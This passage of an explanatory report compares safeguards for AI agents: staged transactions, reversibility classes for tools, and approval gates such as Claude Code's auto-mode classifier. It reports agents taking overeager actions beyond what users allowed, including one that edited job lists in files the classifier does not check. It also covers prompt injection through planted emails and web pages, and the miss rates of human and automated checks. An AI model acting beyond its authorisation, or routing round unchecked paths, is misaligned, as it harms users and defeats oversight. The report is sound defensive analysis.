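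To test Cordon, Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 workflows that each lead to a harmful effect, by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected the other five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command also changed the machine's remote login settings. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted a very large number of files there.

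The team that built Cordon also designed the workflows and adapted the rival defences. The workflows focus on harm spread over several steps, which Cordon was built to handle. The team tested each kind of defence on only five workflows, so the results don't show how many a company would stop by combining defences. They are good evidence that some harmful tasks get past checks at a single point, but they don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

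Cordon doesn't seem to hinder harmless tasks. On a sample from τ-bench, a test of customer-service work, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. On a sample from Terminal-Bench, it solved every task both with and without Cordon. In the 45 risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the experimenters approved every request, and fell to 23.6 seconds when they rejected the risky ones, because the agent stopped earlier.

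All of this applies only to tools that run through Cordon. If a plug-in can make changes without reporting them, Cordon either rejects the call or records that an action was outside its control.

### The invoice in an outbox

Suppose the wholesaler's agent had worked this way, with a single transaction for the week's supplier invoices and a review on Wednesday, just before the $18,400 falls due. By then the transaction contains the following items:

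| Item | Where it waits | What the lineage shows | If the reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account number for the supplier | Shadow copy | It came from Monday's email | The real record keeps the old number |
| Reply with the list of open invoices | Outbox | Internal data is going to the sender of that email | The list never leaves the company |
| Payment of $18,400 | Outbox | The account number came from the same email | The bank never receives the order |

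Cordon's rules forbid making a sensitive change on the basis of untrusted information without further validation, or sending confidential information to an unauthorised recipient. If the wholesaler has labelled outside email as untrusted and its invoice list as confidential, the software can flag all three items before a clerk looks at them. The clerk rings the supplier, learns that the number is false and rejects the batch. The agent can then pay the supplier's old account that afternoon, on time.

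The outbox keeps both the $18,400 and the list of invoices from the thief. A gate on payments could also have saved the money, but the agent would still have sent the list on Monday, two days before the payment gave anyone a reason to be suspicious.

The outcome depends on where the transaction begins and ends. Cordon opens a new one for each task. If the wholesaler treats "answer Monday's email" and "pay Wednesday's invoices" as separate tasks, Monday's transaction may commit before the payment exists. On Wednesday the agent would take the account number from the company's own records, where it looks like any other number. Keeping one transaction open from Monday to Wednesday avoids this, but it also delays replies to honest suppliers until Wednesday.

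The outbox also needs protection against its own failures. If the computer crashes just after releasing the payment, the software may have no record of whether the bank received it, and sending it again could cost another $18,400. Ding and colleagues list such duplicates among the typical failures of agents that restart. Cordon gives each external action a unique key, and after a crash it resends an action only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt didn't go through. Otherwise it leaves the case to a person.

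### Is staging just a later gate?

Supporters of gates can fairly say that an outbox with a reviewer is a gate in a different place. The review can also fail like any other check. If the clerk approves the batch without reading it, any mistaken payment in it goes out and the money is lost.

But the commit gives the checker more to examine. Chen, Dong and colleagues explain formally why this matters. Let H be the full history of a task, and π_M(H) the part of it that a check M can observe. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and π_M(H) = π_M(H′), then M can't distinguish them. A gate that receives only the payment request has this problem, because the request looks the same whether the supplier has really changed banks or a thief wrote the email announcing the change.

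Supporters of approval gates propose showing the reviewer all the earlier steps, which removes much of this disadvantage. But the reviewer still can't see later steps, so no reviewer on Monday could have known that the agent would pay the new account on Wednesday. A reviewer at the commit can use the last step to judge the first before the first takes effect.

The reviewer can also see real results. At an approval gate, the reviewer sees a request to run a cleanup script and has to work out what the script would do. After the script has run in a shadow copy, the reviewer can see that it deleted 4,000 files. This lets people judge an action by its results, as Patil and colleagues wanted, without the risk of acting first. They suggest that outside services offer a similar *dry run*, which previews a command's effect before the user approves it.

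The objection doesn't apply to undo itself. STRATUS tries a repair without prior approval, measures the result and reverses the repair if the service is worse, which no approval gate can do. This works because a cloud service has a health score and an earlier state to return to.

Supporters of approval gates are closer to being right about payments. A payment held in an outbox has no result to inspect, because the bank hasn't received it. The reviewer can see where the account number came from and what else the agent has done, which is more than most payment gates show, but the payment is still only a proposal, and a clerk still has to call the supplier to confirm the details. Staging lets people judge finished work when an agent mostly edits files and records, but when it mostly sends payments and messages, staging is an approval gate that gives the reviewer more information and takes longer.

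## The case for checking only what cannot be undone

Reviewers have limited time, and a mistake that someone can reverse in a minute deserves little of it. Some designers would therefore let an agent read files and make reversible edits freely, and require approval only for actions such as payments and messages to outsiders. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 100 tool calls a day, of which 70 only read data, 20 make edits that the company can reverse exactly, and 10 have effects that nobody can undo. A clerk with 50 minutes for reviews has 30 seconds per call if every call needs approval and 100 seconds if only the 30 changes do. If only the 10 irreversible calls need approval, the clerk has five minutes for each, which is long enough to compare an account number with an old contract.

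Too many requests can also make people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the approach as a standard pattern. The software blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do as well as by whether they can be reversed. An agent that takes an online shop down for an hour may restore every file, but the owner has still lost an hour's sales. A $3 payment may be irreversible but too small to justify having a clerk check it.

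### Learning when to ask for help

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on identifying irreversible actions before language-model agents were common. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) presents a method for learning which actions are irreversible from the order of events. For example, if a vase is seen going from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, whatever happened in between is probably irreversible.

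*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that could get stuck. For example, a robot arm might push a mug out of its reach, and then only a person could put it back. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such states. The robot learns to avoid them, and asks for help when the classifier puts the probability that it is already in one above 50%.

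A person has to label some of the robot's experience to train the classifier, but PAINT reduces the number of labels needed. Once the mug is out of reach, it stays out of reach until someone resets the scene, so the person can check the middle step, rule out half the range, and repeat. This finds the moment of failure in 1,000 steps with about ten answers. On two tasks, arranging a mug and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Other methods that could also ask for help needed significantly more. PAINT still used between about 1,000 and 9,000 labels per task.

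Two features of the robot experiments don't carry over to an office. PAINT asks for help after the mug has fallen, which works because a person can pick it up, but nobody can undo a payment to a thief. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best way to do the task never involves an irreversible step, but paying bills does. The wholesaler's gate must therefore act before each payment and let correct ones through.

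### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by what it would take to undo them. Their examples below come from Git and from SQLite, a small database program. The office examples apply their definitions to the wholesaler.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example from Git or SQLite | Example from the wholesaler's office | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
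| R0, no effect | Nothing | List the changes ready for the next saved version | Look up an invoice | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Save a new version | Edit a supplier's phone number in software that keeps the old one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Create a database table | Book a courier who charges $15 to cancel | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
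| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes ready for the next version | Change who can log in to the bank account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Overwrite data in a database | Send out the list of open invoices | Never act without approval |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back, and no outsider having seen the change. If an audit log shows a supplier's old account number but nobody in the office can edit the record, only the first condition is met. A wrong price on a public website fails the third as soon as a customer sees it. R2 allows small leftovers, such as the empty internal table that can remain after a new database table is deleted.

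Banks may adopt something similar. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action, graded mainly by reversibility. Its lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. A draft memo is fully reversible, a trade is partly reversible while the firm can still cancel it, and a wire transfer is irreversible. Based on the action alone, Hsu and colleagues consider an unsupervised agent that only reads data less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval.

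### Why the tool's name is not enough

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a tool starts in the class of its most serious effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular *arguments*, the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool. For example, if a file-editing tool has an option to preview a change without saving it, a rule can let the preview run freely. The rule has to describe the harmless form exactly. It isn't safe to check only that a database command begins with SELECT, because such a command usually just reads data but can also call a function that changes it. If no rule applies, the tool stays in its original class. An unknown tool counts as R4.

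The class also depends on the owner's setup. Editing a private file can count as R1 if the software first saves a copy and confirms the save. If the save fails, the edit returns to its original class. In the same authors' recovery tests, whether closing a browser tab destroyed a half-written message depended on the browser and the website. An owner can raise any class for a stated reason but can't lower the class of a disclosure, because restoring a backup doesn't change what outsiders have learned.

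A call's classification can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's *session guard* reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out of the company, unless the owner has already approved the destination. Even opening a web page can send data out, as in Fokou's example of the leaked passwords.

### What 536 tools look like

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools, using AI to help draft and check the labels. The tools come from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

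| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable (R1) | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable (R2) | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible (R4) | 115 | 21.5% |

Most tools only read data, and a rule that requires approval for every change would already let those 333 tools run. Sorting the changes by reversibility would free only another 31, because 31 of the 203 tools that change something are R1, while 115 are R4. These figures count each tool once, however often agents use it.

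Even those 31 are doubtful. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave a class to 148. His class matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He left only one of the 31 R1 tools in R1. The review was neither blind nor independent, so it can't establish which labels are right. But it shows how easily two readings of the same definitions can differ, especially over whether an outsider might notice a change and who could reverse it.

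### Can tool makers label their own tools?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already lets toolmakers use four yes-or-no hints to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a toolmaker gives no hints, the default is the worst case for all four. The hints are most commonly used to decide when to ask for confirmation, according to a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). OpenAI's Codex, for example, always asks before calling an outside tool marked as destructive, whatever its other hints.

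A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. Under the standard, developers should therefore not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. One of MCP's creators asked what use such hints are, then. According to the post, they can inform a decision but not enforce one. An owner who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to get it from network controls or a sandbox.

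Honest hints also leave out a lot. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them, about a quarter. None came out as R2, because the hints can't express that an action is reversible for a fee. The difference changed whether the agent would need approval for 61 tools. The hints would let 20 tools run that the registry would stop for approval, and would require approval for 41 that the registry would let through. Some of these errors may be the registry's, though, since Sufi's own review agreed with it so little.

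In their post, the maintainers also describe a problem with any label attached to a single tool. A tool that searches email is harmless in one session but dangerous in another where the agent also reads web pages and can send messages, because an attacker can use a web page to make the agent find private data and send it out. Several proposed hints would help software detect such combinations, some of which Waghmare and Sufi's session guard already handles.

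### POLAR: looking for a way back

The system in *POLAR* searches for a series of actions that would undo the proposed call, rather than looking up a class. A designer first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, if at all. Some tools have an exact inverse, some can be reversed while a certain condition holds, and others can be compensated for at a loss. The rest either use something up for good or affect the outside world.

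Each step u in the way back gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the designer's confidence in the rule. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible one scores 0. The whole path π gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants to order stock from a supplier who accepts cancellations for a small fee. If the designer sets w at 0.9 and the loss at 5%, cancelling scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. POLAR's threshold is 0.80, so the order goes through. If the order would also send a message to a customer, the score falls to zero and POLAR blocks it. One weakness of taking the minimum is that ten steps that each lose 5% get the same score as one such step, even though ten small fees can add up.

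The owner can inspect the path and see which step failed, which is an advantage over asking a language model whether a call looks safe. But POLAR only proposes the path. It doesn't carry it out or simulate the full result of the call, and it relies on the designer having described the tools correctly.

The team tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six models. POLAR blocked every tool call that lacked a good enough way to undo it. This improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four of the six models scored higher, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. At the shop, five of the six scored lower, and the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

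The log of 1,745 blocked calls suggests why. POLAR blocked 52% of them because it found no way to undo them, and nearly all the rest because they affected the outside world. With gpt-oss-120B as the shop's agent, it blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times. POLAR's rules class a return as irreversible, but the customer may have asked for it, so a system that refuses every irreversible action makes a poor assistant. POLAR also has a mode that requests confirmation instead, which seems much closer to what a shop needs, but the team could not verify its results.

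It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In one airline test, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak model may do better when it makes fewer changes. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether POLAR makes agents safer.

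### How much of the job is reversible?

Zhai and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole job. Their reversibility ratio is the share of available tools that change nothing or have exact inverses. An owner can use it to estimate roughly, before the agent starts, how much the agent could do without approval. They also derive a minimum from the ratio, ρ: a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. For the wholesaler, with a ratio of 3/5, that would be at least eight in a run of 20 steps. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so this minimum can be too high. An agent that reads 19 invoices and pays one takes only one irreversible step in 20.

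Zhai and colleagues' experiments test how an agent handles users who change their minds, not approval. The agent plans an event, arranges a trip or publishes a report with simulated tools, and the user revises the instructions just after the agent takes its first action that cannot be exactly reversed. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it, and keeps everything before it. On average this wasted 0.78 steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the work was of similar quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5).

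Quality fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. Most of that drop probably has little to do with undoing, because quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that had the revised instructions from the start and so had nothing to undo. The jobs with more irreversible tools seem to have been harder in other ways.

### Does a selective gate ask less often?

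Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, and counted the calls at which different rules would have required approval. In 1,209 runs the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949 someone had planted malicious instructions, and the attack succeeded in 47 of them. The researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of those 47.

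| Rule | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions needing approval, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 |
| The same classes, with web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The guard covered all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the rule that requires approval for every change. All 11 were in tasks that used Slack, and the guard would have missed them if it had counted web visits as ordinary reading rather than possible leaks. This is good evidence for watching what an agent does after it has read private data, but weaker evidence for sorting changes by reversibility. The guard also only requests approval, and the replay can't show whether a reviewer would have refused.

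The requests in harmless runs are a bigger problem for the middle position. The agent made 8,761 calls in those runs, so the guard would have let about 78% of them through without a request. That is a large reduction from approving every call, but the simpler rule achieves about the same reduction without a registry of classes. The two rules led to the same number of requests in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs. The guard led to more requests in nine runs and fewer in four.

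Checking only irreversible actions was mainly supposed to give the clerk five minutes per request instead of 100 seconds. That gain depended on the clerk no longer reviewing 20 restorable edits a day, but the recorded runs contained hardly any such edits. Saving a copy before adding to a file removed one request from the harmless runs. If reviewers get as many requests as before, they have no more time for each and no less reason to approve by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would not classify an agent as having human approval for each important action if its logs showed that reviewers consistently approved by reflex.

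The result might be different for other kinds of work. Airline, shop and phone-company tasks made up 1,112 of the harmless runs, and an agent that works on a programmer's own files would probably make many more restorable edits. The replay also included no advance budget for compensable actions, and such a budget could remove some requests. Asking only about high-severity actions cut requests by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

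### The invoice again

In the wholesaler's office, the change of account number is R1 and would run without approval. The reply with the list of invoices and the $18,400 payment are both R4, so a clerk would have to approve each. But every payment to an honest supplier is also R4, so the clerk would have to check every payment. If the company pays 40 invoices a week, the clerk gets 40 payment requests, and the R4 class doesn't help the clerk tell which one is false.

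The clerk's best clue is the change of account number, which didn't need approval because it was reversible. The request to approve the payment should therefore show that change. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a prompt organised around the consequences, although the drop from 39 to 29 could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the consequences prompt than with the conventional one (86% compared with 92%).

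The wholesaler could also use the owner's power to raise a class and treat a new account number as R3, even though the software can restore the old one. The clerk would then ring the supplier on Monday, before the agent used the number. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this would probably add only a few requests a year.

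## How often human and automated checks miss a harmful action

The calculation that justified phoning the supplier was based on the call catching nine in ten wrong account numbers. People who approve an agent's actions on a screen do much worse. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, they stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. If the wholesaler's clerk caught wrong account numbers at that rate, an $8 check on an $18,400 invoice would pay for itself only if more than about one in 310 such payments were wrong. With the call catching nine in ten, the threshold is one in 2,070.

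The best measurements come from coding agents, whose software can record every request for approval and every answer.

### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In *auto mode*, a classifier (here, a language model) decides instead whether an action may run. Auto mode has since become the default on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

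Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without a check by the classifier. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because a programmer can review them later with version control. The classifier checks nearly all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The model first gives a quick answer, allow or block, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is allow, the action runs. Otherwise the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. It has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping reviews. It must also judge whether the user authorised this particular action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the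 copies that colleagues share.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those outputs for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

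This protection limits what the classifier can check. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. When Anthropic showed the classifier more information, it missed more actions that went too far. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

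When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to the user.

### The first results

Anthropic published its first figures in March 2026. It ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which Claude had tried to do more than the user allowed.

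| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent that makes 1,000 ordinary calls a day would be wrongly blocked 85 times with the quick answer alone and four times with the full procedure. Anthropic accepted more missed harmful actions to reduce these mistaken blocks, and a company that would lose more from a miss might choose differently.

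The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It therefore left out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, one user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. It conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

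### What 1,053 testers approved

Few people seem to review that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the August experiment, for which an outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

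The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
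| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures are controlled evidence on double checking, although Anthropic doesn't present them that way. If every command had needed approval from both the human tester and the classifier, there would have been 110 misses, compared with 910 for the tester alone and 116 for the classifier alone. Adding the tester to the classifier would therefore have prevented only six misses.

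Part of the reason is that the testers caught so little, but their misses also overlapped with the classifier's. If the two had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused six. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch as well, so multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the checks are independent, underestimates how often both miss.

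Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click fastest may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But that alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than two thirds.

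In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate proves little on its own, because most of the requests are safe and deserve approval. It is more suspicious given that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users will say no when a request is rare and describes a whole piece of work. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather review actions in batches than one at a time.

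Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either done this or turned off permission prompts for shell commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose database is at risk may read more closely than they did. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than the borderline actions in March. It missed 11% of these commands, compared with 17% of the March actions.

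Data from real work support the same conclusion, though less strongly, because users chose the approval mode themselves and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without auto mode, so the gate had almost nothing left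 to stop.

Willison (2026), a programmer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve things all day. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He worries about a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with an ordinary-looking command, when the package that does the fetching steals data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this.

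### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had already tested auto mode on harder cases in April, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request had a clear aim, but many were vague about which items they covered. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a shared job with a nearly identical name must keep running. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to act on.

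The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had allowed, and auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%).

The agent made 51 of those 115 changes by editing files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files there. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list instead. It used the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade the check.

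The classifier did evaluate the other 91 harmful actions, and it allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it evaluated. Simply making it stricter or more lenient would therefore not have helped much, because it was making both kinds of error.

Ji and colleagues are right that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's sample came from everyday work. In the new test, a permitted action and a forbidden one could be commands that differed only in the job number, and the classifier never receives the list showing who owns each job. The classifier missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when the request covered a broad group. This suggests that it responds to how broad a command looks rather than to who owns the target, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

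Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that kind of task the miss rate would fall from 81% to 64%. All four kinds of task were artificial, and the test covered one model and the classifier as it stood in April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in an ordinary week. It is better evidence of what happens when the right and wrong actions look alike, as in the invoice fraud.

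The check did help a little overall. With it, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, against 29.7% without it.

### When the command gives nothing away

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a check that reads only the proposed command can miss harm that depends on other files. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In a badly written or malicious project, it can delete the source code too, and a checker that reads only the command cannot tell that it will.

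Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without any approval check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Anthropic's auto mode. On 682 tasks from another test, where the danger was often easier to see, auto mode reduced the share ending in harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. These percentages are not miss rates, because the agent avoided some of the harm without the check. Wu and colleagues also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

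Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and gives a language model a short report of what happened. The model then keeps the result or discards it. They compared this with giving the same model less to go on:

| What the checking model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
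| The same, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A checker without information about a command's effects can still prevent most of the harm by treating every command as suspect, but it then blocks more than half of the harmless work. Observing the effects in a staged copy let the checker allow the harmless tools. This approval gate depends on staged execution for its evidence, so it works only for effects that can happen inside the copy. Caper cuts the copy off from the network, so it could show that an agent had tried to contact a bank but not where the money would end up. Wu and colleagues also didn't test tools that behave well inside the copy but cause harm outside it.

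*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many unneeded actions a check would allow if an agent tried them. For 97 ordinary office, travel and banking tasks, it proposed thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need. Its scoring counts an irreversible action that affects money or other people 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at a file. Weighted this way, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unneeded calls, while four other systems allowed between 8% and 13% in their standard versions. A crude list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%.

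Not all of those calls would do harm. Auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls a task was entitled to make, and it lowered the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points. One of the tighter systems lowered that share by 35 points or more. But a tighter check doesn't always reduce useful work. Another system, Progent, allowed about 10% of the unneeded calls and did not lower the share of completed tasks when it used the same underlying model, although a different agent did the tasks.

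When Sharma and colleagues repeated their questions word for word, auto mode gave the same verdict only 95% to 96% of the time, so about one call in twenty could pass on one day and fail on another.

### Two errors at Citibank

Banks rely on people to check each other's payments, and these checks failed in two well-known cases at Citibank. In August 2020 the bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, which repaid in full a loan that wasn't due until 2023.

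Three people had approved the transaction. To pay the interest, staff had to process the whole loan in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying it, and divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. They filled in only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but they expected that warning because the interest was supposed to leave. The second and third approvals added almost no protection because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way.

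Citibank discovered the error the next day, asked for the money back and recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's summary of the court case (2022). In 2021 a judge allowed the remaining lenders to keep about $500 million. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the ruling was later overturned, but Citibank had to wait two years for that outcome.

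The other error was larger but did no damage. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), which retells the Financial Times's account, reports that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the mistake. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the posting, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

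Probably at least one of the two people who let the $81 trillion through had not read the amount. The employee who caught the error was looking at balances instead, where an extra sum that large stands out. Citigroup said that it could not have paid out such a sum and that other controls would have kept the money inside the bank. Fortune (2025) reports that the event counted as a "near miss" because no funds had left the bank.

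Neither case provides a miss rate, because the number of bad payments that Citigroup's second checkers caught is not public. The bank did have ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year. The cases are better evidence about when a second person fails to help. In the Revlon case the reviewers shared a false belief, and in 2024 the second check seems to have been a formality.

### What perfect gating would require

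A perfect gate would stop every harmful action without blocking useful ones. It would have to cover every route to an effect, including the file edits that auto mode allows without checking. It would have to predict what each action will do given the system's current state, and identify exactly which targets the user intended. It would also have to check the thousandth action as carefully as the first.

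Small miss rates also add up. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and one of them is dangerous. A check that misses 11% of dangerous calls lets one through about every nine days. At a 1% miss rate, it would still let one through about every 100 days, or three or four a year.

Better software alone would not catch the invoice fraud, because even a trial run in an isolated copy of the system would show only a payment of the correct amount to the account on file. Someone still has to call the supplier, and to do it just as carefully after fifty calls in a row have found nothing wrong.

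## How often undo works when it is needed

Checks let many harmful actions through. In Anthropic's August experiment, the classifier allowed one dangerous command in nine, and the human testers approved six in seven. The damage then depends on whether the owner can undo the action. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often undo works in everyday use. The nearest evidence is an estimate of how many actions are reversible at all, some small laboratory tests, and a few deletions that made the news.

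### Eight calls in a thousand

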